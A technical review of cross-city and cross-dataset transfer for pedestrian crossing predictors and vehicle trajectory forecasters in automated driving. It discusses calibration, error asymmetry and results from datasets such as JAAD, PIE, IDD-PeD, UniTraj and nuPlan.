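A model is calibrated if, among all the pedestrians to whom it gives a 30% chance of crossing, about 30% cross. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into M bins by the probability the model gave, and calculate

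ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average probability and acc(Bₘ) is the share that came true. For a crossing predictor, acc is the share of pedestrians in the bin who crossed. In the invented example, A's model has an ECE of zero in dense traffic and 0.30 in B. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference in any one bin, is 0.50 in B.

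Gesnouin and colleagues calculate ECE from the probability the model gives to the more likely outcome, rather than from the probability of crossing. This method can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 100 pedestrians an 80% chance of crossing, and 60 of them cross. It gives another 100 a 20% chance, and none of them cross. All 200 predictions have a confidence of 80%, and 160 of them are right, so this version of the ECE is zero. The ECE calculated from the probability of crossing is 0.20.

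A planner needs calibrated probabilities because it weighs them against the penalty for each kind of mistake. If slowing unnecessarily has a penalty of 1 and failing to slow for someone who steps out has a penalty of 50, the planner should slow whenever the chance of crossing is above about 2%. If the forecaster gives 1% when the true chance is 5%, the car keeps its speed, and the expected penalty is 2.5 instead of about 1.

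Many studies score crossing predictors by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen pedestrian who crossed above one who didn't. AUC depends only on the ranking, and A's model and B's own model rank pedestrians in the same order because both give higher probabilities to longer gaps. They therefore have the same AUC in city B, so the transfer gap measured by AUC is zero, even though A's model is wrong by 50 percentage points at a 5.5-second gap. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every pedestrian in B a 41% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish those who cross from those who don't.

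### Which errors are dangerous

The dangerous error is to predict that someone, such as a pedestrian about to step out, will give way when they won't. The opposite error mostly wastes time, although needless braking may surprise a driver following closely.

Suppose a planner slows whenever the chance of crossing is at least 30%. The table shows the outcomes in light traffic in the two invented cities, as shares of all gaps.

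| | Car keeps its speed, pedestrian steps out | Car slows, pedestrian waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model in B | 0.1% | 49% | 49% |
| B's own model in B | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| B's model in A | 19% | 3% | 22% |
| A's own model in A | 1% | 20% | 21% |

Judged by total errors, B's model transfers almost perfectly to A, with a gap of about 2 points. But when a pedestrian steps out, it fails to slow 19% of the time, compared with 1% for A's own model. A's model makes far more total errors in B, but they mostly just waste time.

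Average displacement error (ADE) hides the difference too, because it doesn't depend on the direction of a mistake. For example, suppose an automated car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car that is 25 metres from the junction and travelling at 10 m/s. The other driver may brake at 2 m/s² and stop just before the junction, or carry on and reach it in 2.5 seconds. If the forecaster predicts braking and the driver carries on, the ADE over 4 seconds, measured every half second, is 6.4 metres and the final error is 16 metres. The opposite mistake, predicting that the driver will carry on when they brake, gives the same two errors. But the first mistake may lead the automated car to turn into the other car's path, while the second makes it wait when it could have gone.

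*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) argues that evaluation has to account for this asymmetry when a planner acts on the forecasts. Scoring only the best of several predicted paths makes the problem worse, because it also ignores the probability the forecaster gave each path.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) tested how well displacement error identifies dangerous paths chosen by planners. For any one planner, larger errors tended to go with more hazards, but the relationship was weaker across planners. Errors measured over 5 seconds were a better guide than errors measured over 3, because many failures became visible only after the vehicle had committed to a manoeuvre, such as entering another car's path.

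## Results for pedestrian crossing predictors

Most published tests of crossing predictors use JAAD and PIE, two public collections of dashboard-camera video. JAAD, by Rasouli and colleagues, has 346 clips. Several of the same researchers later recorded PIE, which has six hours of continuous video from Toronto. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) added a dataset from crowded Indian streets, where many roads have no signals, marked crossings or pavements.

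| | JAAD | PIE | IDD-PeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Mostly Kremenchuk and Toronto | Toronto | India |
| Conditions | Varied weather | Daytime, clear weather | Day and night, varied weather |
| Pedestrians | About 2,800 | About 1,800 | About 5,000 |
| Labelled frames | 75,000 | 293,000 | 205,000 |
| Speed of the filming car | Categories such as "moving slow" | Measured | Measured |

In all three datasets, annotators drew a box around each pedestrian and labelled what the person did. PIE also has separate labels for intending to cross and actually crossing, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). IDD-PeD's labels record whether the pedestrian and the car carrying the camera affected each other's movements.

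JAAD has two versions. JAAD-behaviour contains mainly people who cross or are about to. JAAD-all adds about 2,100 people who are visible but away from the road and do not cross (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025, *TrajFusionNet*). PIE includes everyone close enough to the road, whether or not they mean to cross, and 28% of them cross.

### Eleven predictors tested on each other's data

In 2022, Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven crossing predictors on each of PIE, JAAD-behaviour and JAAD-all, and tested each on all three. Some of the models classified a single image, while others combined video with the position of the pedestrian's limbs. They all used an observation window of 16 frames, about half a second, and none used the car's speed, because JAAD does not give it as a number.

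Every model did much worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guessing weighted by how often pedestrians crossed. No model was clearly the best across datasets, and general video networks pretrained on sports clips did about as well as networks designed for pedestrians.

The researchers also averaged the predictions of three copies of each model, one trained on each dataset. These averages had AUCs from 0.50 (chance level) to 0.78 on PIE, and at most 0.63 on JAAD-behaviour. These scores are low given that one of the three copies had trained on the test dataset. PCPA, a network that combines video, limb positions and the pedestrian's position in the image, scored 0.69 on PIE in this test, compared with 0.86 when it trains only on PIE and also receives the car's speed.

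Models that ranked pedestrians about equally well could differ greatly in calibration. On JAAD-all, SPI-Net's averaged predictions had an AUC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.22, while C3D's had an AUC of 0.70 and a calibration error of 0.03. Calibrating a model on one dataset with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a single number chosen on validation data, did not keep it calibrated on others. Among six versions of one video network, the version with temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error (0.042) when training and test data came from the same dataset, but the second highest (0.085) in the test that averaged three copies.

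These results give little evidence about differences in local habits. JAAD and PIE both include Toronto, and they differ in how the researchers chose the pedestrians and how large those pedestrians appear in the image. Models trained on JAAD-behaviour also did badly on JAAD-all, which comes from the same cities, cameras and clips. The two differ mainly in which pedestrians the researchers included, so a predictor can fail even when the city stays the same.

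### Correcting for a different share of crossings

By the counts of Gesnouin and colleagues, 402 of 648 cases in JAAD-behaviour are crossings (62%), compared with 490 of 2,580 in JAAD-all (19%). Suppose a well-calibrated predictor trained on JAAD-behaviour gives a pedestrian a 0.50 chance of crossing. Bayes' theorem shows how to correct this probability for JAAD-all, if people who cross look the same in both sets and so do people who don't:

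p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where p is the original probability, p′ is the corrected one, and π and π′ are the shares of crossings in the old and new data. The odds of a crossing are 402/246 = 1.63 in JAAD-behaviour and 490/2,090 = 0.23 in JAAD-all, so the correction divides the odds by about 7. A probability of 0.50 means odds of 1, which become 0.143, and p′ is 0.143/1.143, or about 0.13. In the same way, 0.80 becomes 0.36 and 0.90 becomes 0.56.

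The correction is too strong if the extra people in the new data look different from those in the old. The people added to JAAD-all were away from the road. If the predictor can tell them apart from a woman standing at the kerb, adding them doesn't change her chance of crossing. Half of the people who look like her still cross, so the right probability for her would stay close to 0.50. An engineer who moves a predictor to a city with fewer crossings therefore needs to know whether the extra non-crossers are standing at the kerb or walking along the pavement.

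The result also depends on how researchers count pedestrians. *ACIT* (2025), which presents another crossing predictor, counts 495 who cross and 191 who don't in JAAD-behaviour, plus the 2,100 non-crossers in JAAD-all. Using these counts changes the result from 0.50 to 0.08.

Training methods can also change the starting share. Gesnouin and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer outcome, so that crossing and not crossing counted equally in training. For a model trained this way, π in the formula is 0.5, whatever the share in the data. Its predictions therefore need correcting even on the dataset it was trained on. A prediction of 0.50 should become 0.62 on JAAD-behaviour and 0.19 on JAAD-all.

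The formula leaves the ranking of pedestrians unchanged, so it cannot raise a low AUC. The poor AUCs in the eleven-model test must have other causes, such as differences in how the pedestrians look or in which non-crossers the dataset includes.

### Models trained in Germany and tested in Japan

Zhang and colleagues removed most of these problems by using the virtual-reality experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo, where both groups crossed the same street and the same system recorded them. Instead of video, their models used measurements such as the pedestrian's waiting time, missed gaps and walking speed. The models predicted the size of the gap she would take, whether she would use the zebra crossing, and her path across the road. These are the errors of the neural networks:

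| | Tested in Japan, trained in Japan | Tested in Japan, trained in Germany | Tested in Germany, trained in Germany | Tested in Germany, trained in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of accepted gap | 1.044 s | 1.054 s | 1.075 s | 1.086 s |
| Use of zebra crossing | 5.7% wrong | 9.1% wrong | 5.7% wrong | 8.8% wrong |
| Path, all pedestrians | 0.67 m | 0.95 m | 0.69 m | 0.71 m |
| Path, people crossing directly | 0.68 m | 1.38 m | 0.68 m | 0.62 m |

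Participants in Japan were more cautious than those in Germany, but the transfer gap in prediction error was only about 0.01 seconds in each direction. Models trained and tested in the same country had a small advantage because trials by the same people could appear in both their training and test data. When the researchers kept each person's trials together in either the training or the test data, the network trained in Japan had a slightly smaller error in Germany (1.097 seconds) than the network trained there (1.132 seconds).

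Differences in behaviour between countries don't necessarily make such a predictor worse, partly because its inputs already reflect local habits. Someone who has let six gaps pass is probably cautious, wherever she lives. If cautious people in Germany and Japan choose similar gaps after similar waits, a model that receives the waiting time and the missed gaps can predict accurately in both countries. More people in Japan wait a long time, but this only changes how often the model receives long waiting times (covariate shift).

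**Differences between individuals also make small differences between countries hard to detect.** The average error is about a second even within one country. If a model's errors follow a bell curve and average 1.05 seconds in size, a bias of 0.3 seconds in a new country raises the average only to about 1.08 seconds. A bias of one second would raise it to about 1.34 seconds.

Even if a model predicts the gap with only a small error, a car may not be able to use it to predict when a pedestrian will step out. The model's inputs include the pedestrian's full waiting time, which is unknown until they start crossing. A car needs the probability that the pedestrian will take the gap in front of it, and this is more sensitive to a small bias. If the critical gap falls by 0.3 seconds and the logistic curve has a slope of 1.5 per second, a 50% chance of crossing becomes 61%.

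The largest failure was for people in Japan who crossed the road directly instead of using the zebra crossing. The network trained in Germany predicted their paths with an average error of 1.38 metres, about twice that of the network trained in Japan. When the researchers kept each person's trials together, the German network's error was 2.00 metres. For people in Japan who used the zebra crossing, the two networks had nearly the same error (0.634 metres for the German network and 0.626 for the Japanese one).

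The likely cause is a difference in how people decided where to cross. Participants in Japan usually chose whether to use the zebra crossing before they stepped off the kerb, and those who didn't use it walked fairly straight across. Some participants in Germany changed their minds in the road, and the average path of those who crossed directly passed closer to the zebra crossing. A network trained on these German paths may predict a drift towards the zebra crossing that rarely happens in Japan. The network trained in Japan did not have this problem in Germany, so testing in only one direction would have given the wrong impression of how well these models transfer.

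The researchers removed most of this error by adding the distance and speed of the nearest cars, and the distance to the zebra crossing, at the moment the pedestrian entered the road. They also tried random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For people in Japan who crossed directly, the random forest trained in Germany had an error of 1.42 metres without the extra inputs and 0.37 metres with them. The one trained in Japan had an error of 0.79 metres without them and 0.34 metres with them. The extra inputs therefore reduced the transfer gap from 0.63 metres to 0.03. However, they are available only once the pedestrian is in the road, which leaves a car less time to brake.

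The choice of model mattered for the zebra crossing too. A random forest trained in Germany was wrong about 17% of people in Japan, compared with 9% for the neural network, even though the two had similar error rates within Germany (8% and 6%).

### Pooling the two countries

Zhang and colleagues then compared four ways of using data from both countries. They trained a separate model for each country, a single model on the pooled data, a pooled model that also received the person's country as an input, and a pooled model that used clusters.

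A clustering algorithm grouped similar cases without using their country. To predict gap size and zebra crossing use, it grouped trials by their inputs. To predict paths, it sorted the training examples into three groups, which turned out to be people who used the zebra crossing, people who crossed directly and people who did something in between. A classifier then predicted which group a new pedestrian belonged to, and the model used that group to predict the pedestrian's path. The table averages the results for the two countries. No participant's trials appear in both the training and test data.

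| | Gap error | Correct about zebra crossing | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1.082 s | 94.1% | 0.79 m |
| Pooled data | 1.064 s | 95.2% | 0.73 m |
| Pooled data, country as an input | 1.076 s | 94.1% | 0.73 m |
| Pooled data, clusters | 1.055 s | 94.8% | 0.65 m |

Pooling improved all three predictions, but only slightly for gap size and zebra crossing use. Clustering helped most with predicting paths, where people who use the zebra crossing move quite differently from those who cross directly. Including which country each person came from as a model input added almost nothing. That fits the finding that people within each country differ from one another far more than the two national averages do.

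Pooling also doubled the training data, from about 60 people to about 120. Testing whether the variety of people helped would require comparing the pooled model with one trained on 120 people from a single country. The pooled models were tested only in Germany and Japan, where their training data came from, so the results do not show whether pooling would improve predictions in a third country.

### Indian streets

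Bokkasam and colleagues tested eight crossing predictors on the Indian dataset IDD-PeD. PCPA did best, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on PIE and 0.79 on JAAD. A more recent network that matched PCPA on PIE scored 0.61 on IDD-PeD.

They set aside 70% of the Indian data for training, so they probably retrained each model on it, though they do not say so outright. If they did, the fall from 0.86 to 0.71 shows that Indian streets are harder to predict from this kind of video, not that a model trained in Toronto transfers badly. They describe the fall as a lack of robustness, which could be misread as a failure to transfer.

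Some of the difficulty comes from recording conditions. On IDD-PeD, PCPA scored 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night, and PIE has no night footage. Comparing only daytime footage reduces the difference between the datasets from 0.15 to 0.12. The car's movement may also contribute. The median speed in IDD-PeD is about 30 km/h, while the car in PIE is often stationary, so the camera is still.

The effect of road layout is less clear. PCPA did better at places without signals or marked crossings (0.72) than at places with them (0.66), although Bokkasam and colleagues argue that pedestrians are harder to predict at places without them. It did slightly worse when the pedestrian and the car reacted to each other (0.69) than when they did not (0.73). The dataset has many rolling crossings, which the labels "crossing" and "not crossing" fit poorly, and drivers seldom yield, even at marked crossings.

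Whether the pedestrian and car reacted to each other made a larger difference to models that predict the pedestrian's path. Bokkasam and colleagues tested four of these models. The most accurate, SGNet, had a squared error after 1.5 seconds about 2.6 times as large when the two reacted to each other as when they didn't. Errors were also larger on IDD-PeD than on PIE or JAAD, but the researchers measured them in pixels, so the comparison depends partly on how close the pedestrians were to the camera.

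### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Landry and Akhloufi (2026, *TrajFusionNet+*) trained six predictors on PIE and JAAD-all together and scored them on each dataset. They argue that testing a single model in several places is closer to real use, because companies do not usually retrain a car's model for every environment. But both datasets were in the training data, so this test does not show how well a model would predict crossings somewhere new.

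Most scores were well below those of models trained on one dataset, partly because the researchers had to leave out the car's speed, which JAAD does not give as a number. The table shows the AUC of their own model, TrajFusionNet+, in each case.

| | PIE | JAAD-all |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one dataset, with speed | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Trained on one dataset, without speed | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Trained on both datasets, without speed | 0.84 | 0.78 |

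On PIE, 0.05 of the 0.07 fall came from removing the speed and 0.02 from pooling the data. On JAAD-all, removing the speed made no difference and pooling lowered the AUC by 0.08. Pooling had helped with the German and Japanese data, perhaps because everyone crossed the same virtual street and the same system measured them. PIE and JAAD-all differ in their cameras, how researchers chose the clips and the share of people who cross.

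After training on both datasets, one of the other models predicted that every pedestrian in JAAD-all would cross. It was right 20% of the time, roughly the share who did.

Researchers have also tried general vision-language models, which were not trained specifically on crossing data. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, gave four of them 16 video frames with the pedestrian marked in red and asked whether the person would cross. The videos came from JAAD, PIE and a small dataset of busy junctions called FU-PIP. The table compares the best of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4V, with the most accurate specialised predictor on each dataset.

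| | GPT-4V, accuracy | Best specialised model, accuracy | GPT-4V, AUC | Best specialised model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | 74% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PIE | 81% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| FU-PIP | 74% | 73% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Azarmi and colleagues conclude that vision-language models outperform specialised ones, but their results only partly support this. GPT-4V had higher accuracy on JAAD and FU-PIP but lower AUC on all three datasets, and on PIE it made about twice as many errors as the best specialised model. The JAAD test has only 126 examples, so the 95% margin of error on GPT-4V's accuracy is about 8 points, twice its lead. On FU-PIP, it predicted just one more pedestrian correctly out of 94.

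This is not a clean zero-shot test either, because an automatic search refined the wording of the prompts on 365 validation examples from the same three datasets. GPT-4V's accuracy on those examples rose from 54% to 72% over the successive stages of the prompt. The best wording told the model how the car's speed had changed over the previous few frames. An engineer who used the same prompt in a new city would need some labelled examples from there to know whether it was still the best one.

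Other tests of vision-language models are narrower. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on only the 126 JAAD clips, without training it on crossing data. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) used virtual reality video from the pedestrian's viewpoint. Without further training, the vision-language models did worse than a small network built for the task. After the researchers trained a small share of the models' parameters on crossing examples, the best one beat that network by 9% in accuracy. Newer models may do better than GPT-4V, an early vision-language model.

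## Results for vehicle trajectory forecasters

Researchers have tested vehicle forecasters on far more data than crossing predictors, because several companies that run automated cars have published large collections of recorded traffic. Yandex, a Russian technology company, released an early collection of 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) trained forecasters on dry-weather scenes from Moscow, then tested them on other scenes from Moscow, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in the United States. The average displacement error of one of the best forecasters, counting only the closest of its paths, was 0.73 metres in Moscow and 0.92 metres in the two other cities. The error rose by less in a second set of places (Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, and Modiin in Israel), from 0.72 metres to 0.79 metres.

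The scenes from outside Moscow include rain and snow, so the weather changed along with the city. The researchers also trained only on Moscow, with no reference model for the other cities, so those cities may simply be harder to predict. When Malinin and colleagues used the forecasters' uncertainty to pick out the scenes from outside Moscow, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) still uses the Yandex recordings to test methods of detecting unfamiliar scenes.

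Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) tested two leading forecasters on four datasets, including the Yandex one, in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*. They also showed how estimating a forecast's uncertainty could improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. Feng and colleagues say this work found a gap between datasets but gave little insight into its sources.

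### UniTraj: three datasets in one format

In 2024, Feng and colleagues combined nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a framework called UniTraj. The combined data contained more than 2 million vehicle trajectories from 1,337 hours of driving in 15 cities.

They first converted every file to a common format from an earlier simulation project, ScenarioNet. They then made the contents comparable:

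- They cut every clip to 8 seconds and used 2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 6.
- They redrew each scene from the position of the vehicle to be predicted.
- They kept only the position, speed and heading of each road user, and calculated acceleration. They left out vehicle size, which nuScenes lacks.
- They spaced the points on every map half a metre apart and used the map within 100 metres of the vehicle.

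This could not remove every difference. Each dataset's creators had already chosen which vehicles to predict, and noise in their labels remained.

The researchers trained three neural networks, AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). Each network outputs six paths with a probability for each. The score, Brier-minFDE, is the final displacement error of the closest path plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gave that path. If the closest path ends 2 metres from the true final position and had a probability of 0.4, the score is 2 + 0.36 = 2.36. Lower scores are better. Each cell below gives the scores of MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, in that order.

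| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 trajectories) | 2.86 / 3.06 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.68 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 7.16 / 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 / 3.69 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.38 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.80 / 4.43 |
| Waymo (1,800,000) | 3.10 / 3.12 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.60 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.10 / 2.47 |
| All three | 2.27 / 2.32 / 3.07 | 1.99 / 2.12 / 2.54 | 2.13 / 2.09 / 2.47 |

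In every column, a network trained on one other dataset did worse than the same network trained on the test dataset. For MTR, the transfer gap ranged from 0.24 (trained on Waymo, tested on nuScenes) to 5.25 (trained on nuScenes, tested on Waymo). Training on Waymo gave the best results on the other datasets, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes.

The smallest gap makes transfer look better than it is, because the nuScenes reference model was trained on only 32,000 trajectories. MTR trained on all three datasets scored 2.27 on nuScenes, 0.83 better than the Waymo-trained model.

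### What pooling the datasets added

Pooling the training data improved MTR's score by 21% on nuScenes and 4% on Argoverse 2, but made no difference on Waymo, which supplied about nine-tenths of the pooled data. AutoBot did slightly worse on Argoverse 2 after pooling, and the researchers suggest the model was too small to make full use of the extra data. The MTR trained on the pooled data ranked first on the public nuScenes leaderboard when they submitted it.

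Most of the improvement came from manoeuvres that are rare in nuScenes. On that dataset, MTR's score fell from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 for U-turns to the right, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for vehicles going straight. The pooled model was slightly worse for stationary vehicles, with the score rising from 2.15 to 2.23, although Feng and colleagues write that it was better for every type of trajectory.

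The study also grouped vehicles by how far their final positions were from a simple extrapolation of their past movement. Pooling helped with easy and moderately difficult cases, but the score for the hardest group barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20.

To test whether Waymo's advantage came only from its size, the researchers trained AutoBot on 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. Averaged over the two datasets each version had not seen, the Waymo-trained version scored 4.23, the Argoverse 2 version 4.87 and the nuScenes version 5.68. The ranking did not change, so size does not fully explain the advantage. The researchers attribute the rest to Waymo's greater diversity. Turns are about twice as common in Waymo, and only 24% of its vehicles fall in the easiest group, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

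Dataset size still mattered a good deal. Increasing the Waymo training data from 30,000 trajectories to 1.8 million improved AutoBot's score on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23. The diversity in this experiment was in manoeuvres and difficulty, which falls under covariate shift, so the results don't directly show whether diversity in driving habits would help.

### Results that depend on how researchers cut the clips

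Yao and colleagues found nearly the reverse of UniTraj's result for two of the same datasets. The raw error of their small model, EP-Q, did not increase when they trained it on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo, but it increased a lot in the other direction. In UniTraj, MTR's score worsened from 2.08 to 4.68 when it was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo.

Feng and colleagues gave their models 2 seconds of past motion, while Yao and colleagues gave theirs 5, which may have made the Waymo scenes easier for EP-Q. Yao and colleagues also suspect that Waymo's recordings contain less noise, which would make them an easier test for a model trained on noisier data, but they don't settle on a cause.

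Both studies suggest that a smaller network can lose less accuracy when it moves to another dataset. EP-Q has 345,000 parameters, and QCNet, a competing forecaster, has 7.6 million. When both were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, EP-Q had a transfer gap of 0.12 metres in average displacement error, measured on the closest of six predicted paths, against 0.30 for QCNet. In UniTraj, also from Waymo to Argoverse 2, the smaller AutoBot had a gap of 0.72, against 1.55 for MTR. The comparison with QCNet is not quite fair, because the researchers had to limit how much of each scene QCNet received to fit their hardware.

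Some newer tests don't include a reference model trained on the target dataset. *RetroMotion* (2025) trained a forecaster on Waymo and scored it on Argoverse 2 and on V2X-Seq, a Chinese dataset. Wayformer, one of the models used for comparison, had a Brier-minFDE of 3.60 on Argoverse 2 and 2.36 on V2X-Seq. The lower error on V2X-Seq may be due to its shorter forecasts, which covered 5 seconds instead of 6, rather than better transfer to China. The paper didn't include a model trained on V2X-Seq, so the transfer gap is unknown.

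### Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore

To hold the recording method fixed, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on single cities within nuPlan, using 10,000 trajectories from each. These are the Brier-minFDE scores:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

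The model trained in Singapore did worst on average, which the researchers expected because people there drive on the left. Driving side doesn't explain the results of the model trained in Boston, whose transfer gap was larger in Pittsburgh (1.7), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (1.3). The model trained in Pittsburgh had a gap of only 0.5 in Boston.

The Pittsburgh left, the local custom of turning left before oncoming traffic sets off, is unlikely to explain the gap. If it appeared in one trajectory in a hundred, each of those forecasts would have to be about 170 metres worse to raise the average error by 1.7 metres. The cause must affect far more vehicles, as differences in speed or road layout would. The local model may also have done better partly because some of its training scenes came from the same junctions as the test scenes.

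*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* draws a different conclusion about Singapore. It tested how well a forecaster transfers between Boston and Singapore, and the forecaster beat its competitors by a wider margin when trained in Singapore. The paper suggests that Singapore's varied and difficult traffic provides better training data. Neither paper tested its explanation, for example by mirroring the Singapore recordings so that everyone drives on the right.

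These experiments provide little evidence about cultural differences. Singapore is the only city in UniTraj outside the United States, and the main tests cover only vehicles. Feng and colleagues also ran one small pedestrian test using AutoBot. When trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, it scored 25% worse than the Waymo reference model. When trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, it scored 14% worse than the Argoverse 2 reference model. The corresponding figures for vehicles were 79% and 29%. Both datasets come from American cities, so the test couldn't detect differences between countries, such as those between Strasbourg and Nagoya.

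### German junctions and San Francisco

*DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) presents 12 hours of drone recordings from three German sites (a junction beside a busy pedestrian area in Munich, a car park in Sindelfingen and a junction near the University of Stuttgart) and one junction in San Francisco. Selzer and Flohr tested ScePT, a forecaster that divides the people and vehicles in a scene into small interacting groups, on the San Francisco recordings and on nuScenes. The table gives the final displacement error after 4 seconds, with a single predicted path.

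| Tested on | Trained on | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Munich | 0.80 m | 0.41 m |
| San Francisco | All three German sites | 0.98 m | 0.41 m |
| San Francisco | German sites and San Francisco | 0.60 m | 0.38 m |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 3.00 m | 1.04 m |
| nuScenes | Munich | 3.05 m | 0.99 m |
| nuScenes | nuScenes and Munich | 1.67 m | 0.98 m |

Adding recordings from San Francisco to the German training data cut the error for vehicles in San Francisco by 39%. But the test used only about 21 scenarios from a single junction, and the model had trained on other recordings of that junction, so it may have learned about the junction and nothing about American drivers.

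Adding two more German sites to the Munich data made the vehicle forecasts in San Francisco worse. One of those sites is the car park, where people drive irregularly. More varied training data therefore does not guarantee better transfer, although it helped in UniTraj.

Local data made almost no difference for pedestrians. This is consistent with the large differences in crossing habits between countries, because those show up mainly at the kerb and most pedestrians in a recording are probably just walking.

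On nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, the model trained at one junction in Munich did about as well as the model trained on nuScenes itself, with a transfer gap of only 0.05 metres for vehicles. This small gap doesn't show that the Munich model transferred well, because the nuScenes model was a weak reference. Training on both datasets cut the error by 44%, and the Munich model was almost 1.4 metres worse than this pooled model. Selzer and Flohr looked at the scenes with the largest differences and found that the pooled model predicted more passive driving, which was usually closer to what happened.

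### How much of the gap is visual

Most of these forecasters use positions and maps that other software has already extracted from sensor data. A system that works directly from camera images must also handle unfamiliar buildings, trees and light. *CityGen* introduces a benchmark that tests this by training on Singapore and testing on Boston. Its planning test uses UniAD, a network that detects road users, forecasts their movements and plans the car's path. The score is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

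CityGen generates artificial images from real Singapore scenes. It keeps the lanes and the positions of all road users fixed and changes the surroundings to resemble Boston, using unlabelled Boston video as a guide. The cars still follow Singapore's roads and drive on the left, so any gain must come from how the city looks.

| UniAD trained on | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Boston | 0.871 | 0.373% |
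| Singapore only | 1.045 | 0.442% |
| Singapore, with CityGen images | 0.984 | 0.350% |

The artificial images closed about 35% of the planning gap (0.061 of 0.174). When the developers generated the images from descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, the planning error was 1.169, worse than with no artificial images. The gain therefore seems to come from Boston's appearance and not just from extra training.

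The collision rate is less informative, because collisions are probably too rare to rank the methods reliably. With CityGen images, the rate was even lower than for the model trained on both cities. Panacea, a competing image generator, gave a slightly smaller planning error (0.982) than CityGen but the highest collision rate of all the methods (0.555%).

The other 65% of the planning gap includes the effects of road layout and the side of the road people drive on, and may include the effect of the amount of training data, so it can't be attributed to behaviour alone. The model trained on both cities had 28,130 training samples, while the one trained on Singapore had 12,435. Halving the real data raised the planning error of the CityGen version by 0.132, which suggests that the amount of data alone could account for much of the 0.174. The gap may also be overstated if the model trained on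 both cities had seen some of the Boston test scenes.

In other tasks, the artificial images closed 46% of the gap for detecting objects, measured by average precision, but only 23% for mapping the road from camera images. Road mapping depends heavily on the shape of the streets, which the artificial images kept as it was in Singapore.

### Looking for the effect of drivers' habits

Road layout can reduce accuracy without any change of city or camera. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 45,000 Waymo scenes by the shape of the road network and kept some groups out of training. The held-out roads were mostly long, straight corridors with few crossing points. Four forecasters that use the map had final displacement errors 8% to 37% larger on these roads than on the road types included in training. A simple model that used only the vehicle's own past movement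 did about 5% better on the held-out roads, so they were not harder in themselves. With a random split of the same scenes, errors changed by about 1% or less.

The viewpoint of the training recordings also matters. *HetroD* tested MTR and Wayformer with the UniTraj method on drone recordings of dense mixed traffic. Models trained on other drone recordings did better than models trained on recordings from cars, which lose sight of road users when something blocks the view. MTR trained on Waymo also tended to overestimate how far vehicles would travel, which could reflect slower traffic, more cautious drivers or both.

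Some of the worst failures occur when a model is used in a place that drives on the opposite side of the road from its training data. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a policy trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and drove head-on into another vehicle. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in vision-language models trained only on data from countries that drive on the right. In countries that drive on the left, the models still described scenes well, but their planning worsened more than their descriptions did.

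Researchers often name driver behaviour as one cause of the drop in accuracy, but none of these tests has measured how much of the drop is due to it. Park, Lim and Ju (2026), in *COTTA*, attribute the loss of accuracy between American and Korean roads to traffic patterns, infrastructure and driving behaviour together. Westny and colleagues list layouts, behaviour and sensors, but neither paper estimates how much each factor contributes.

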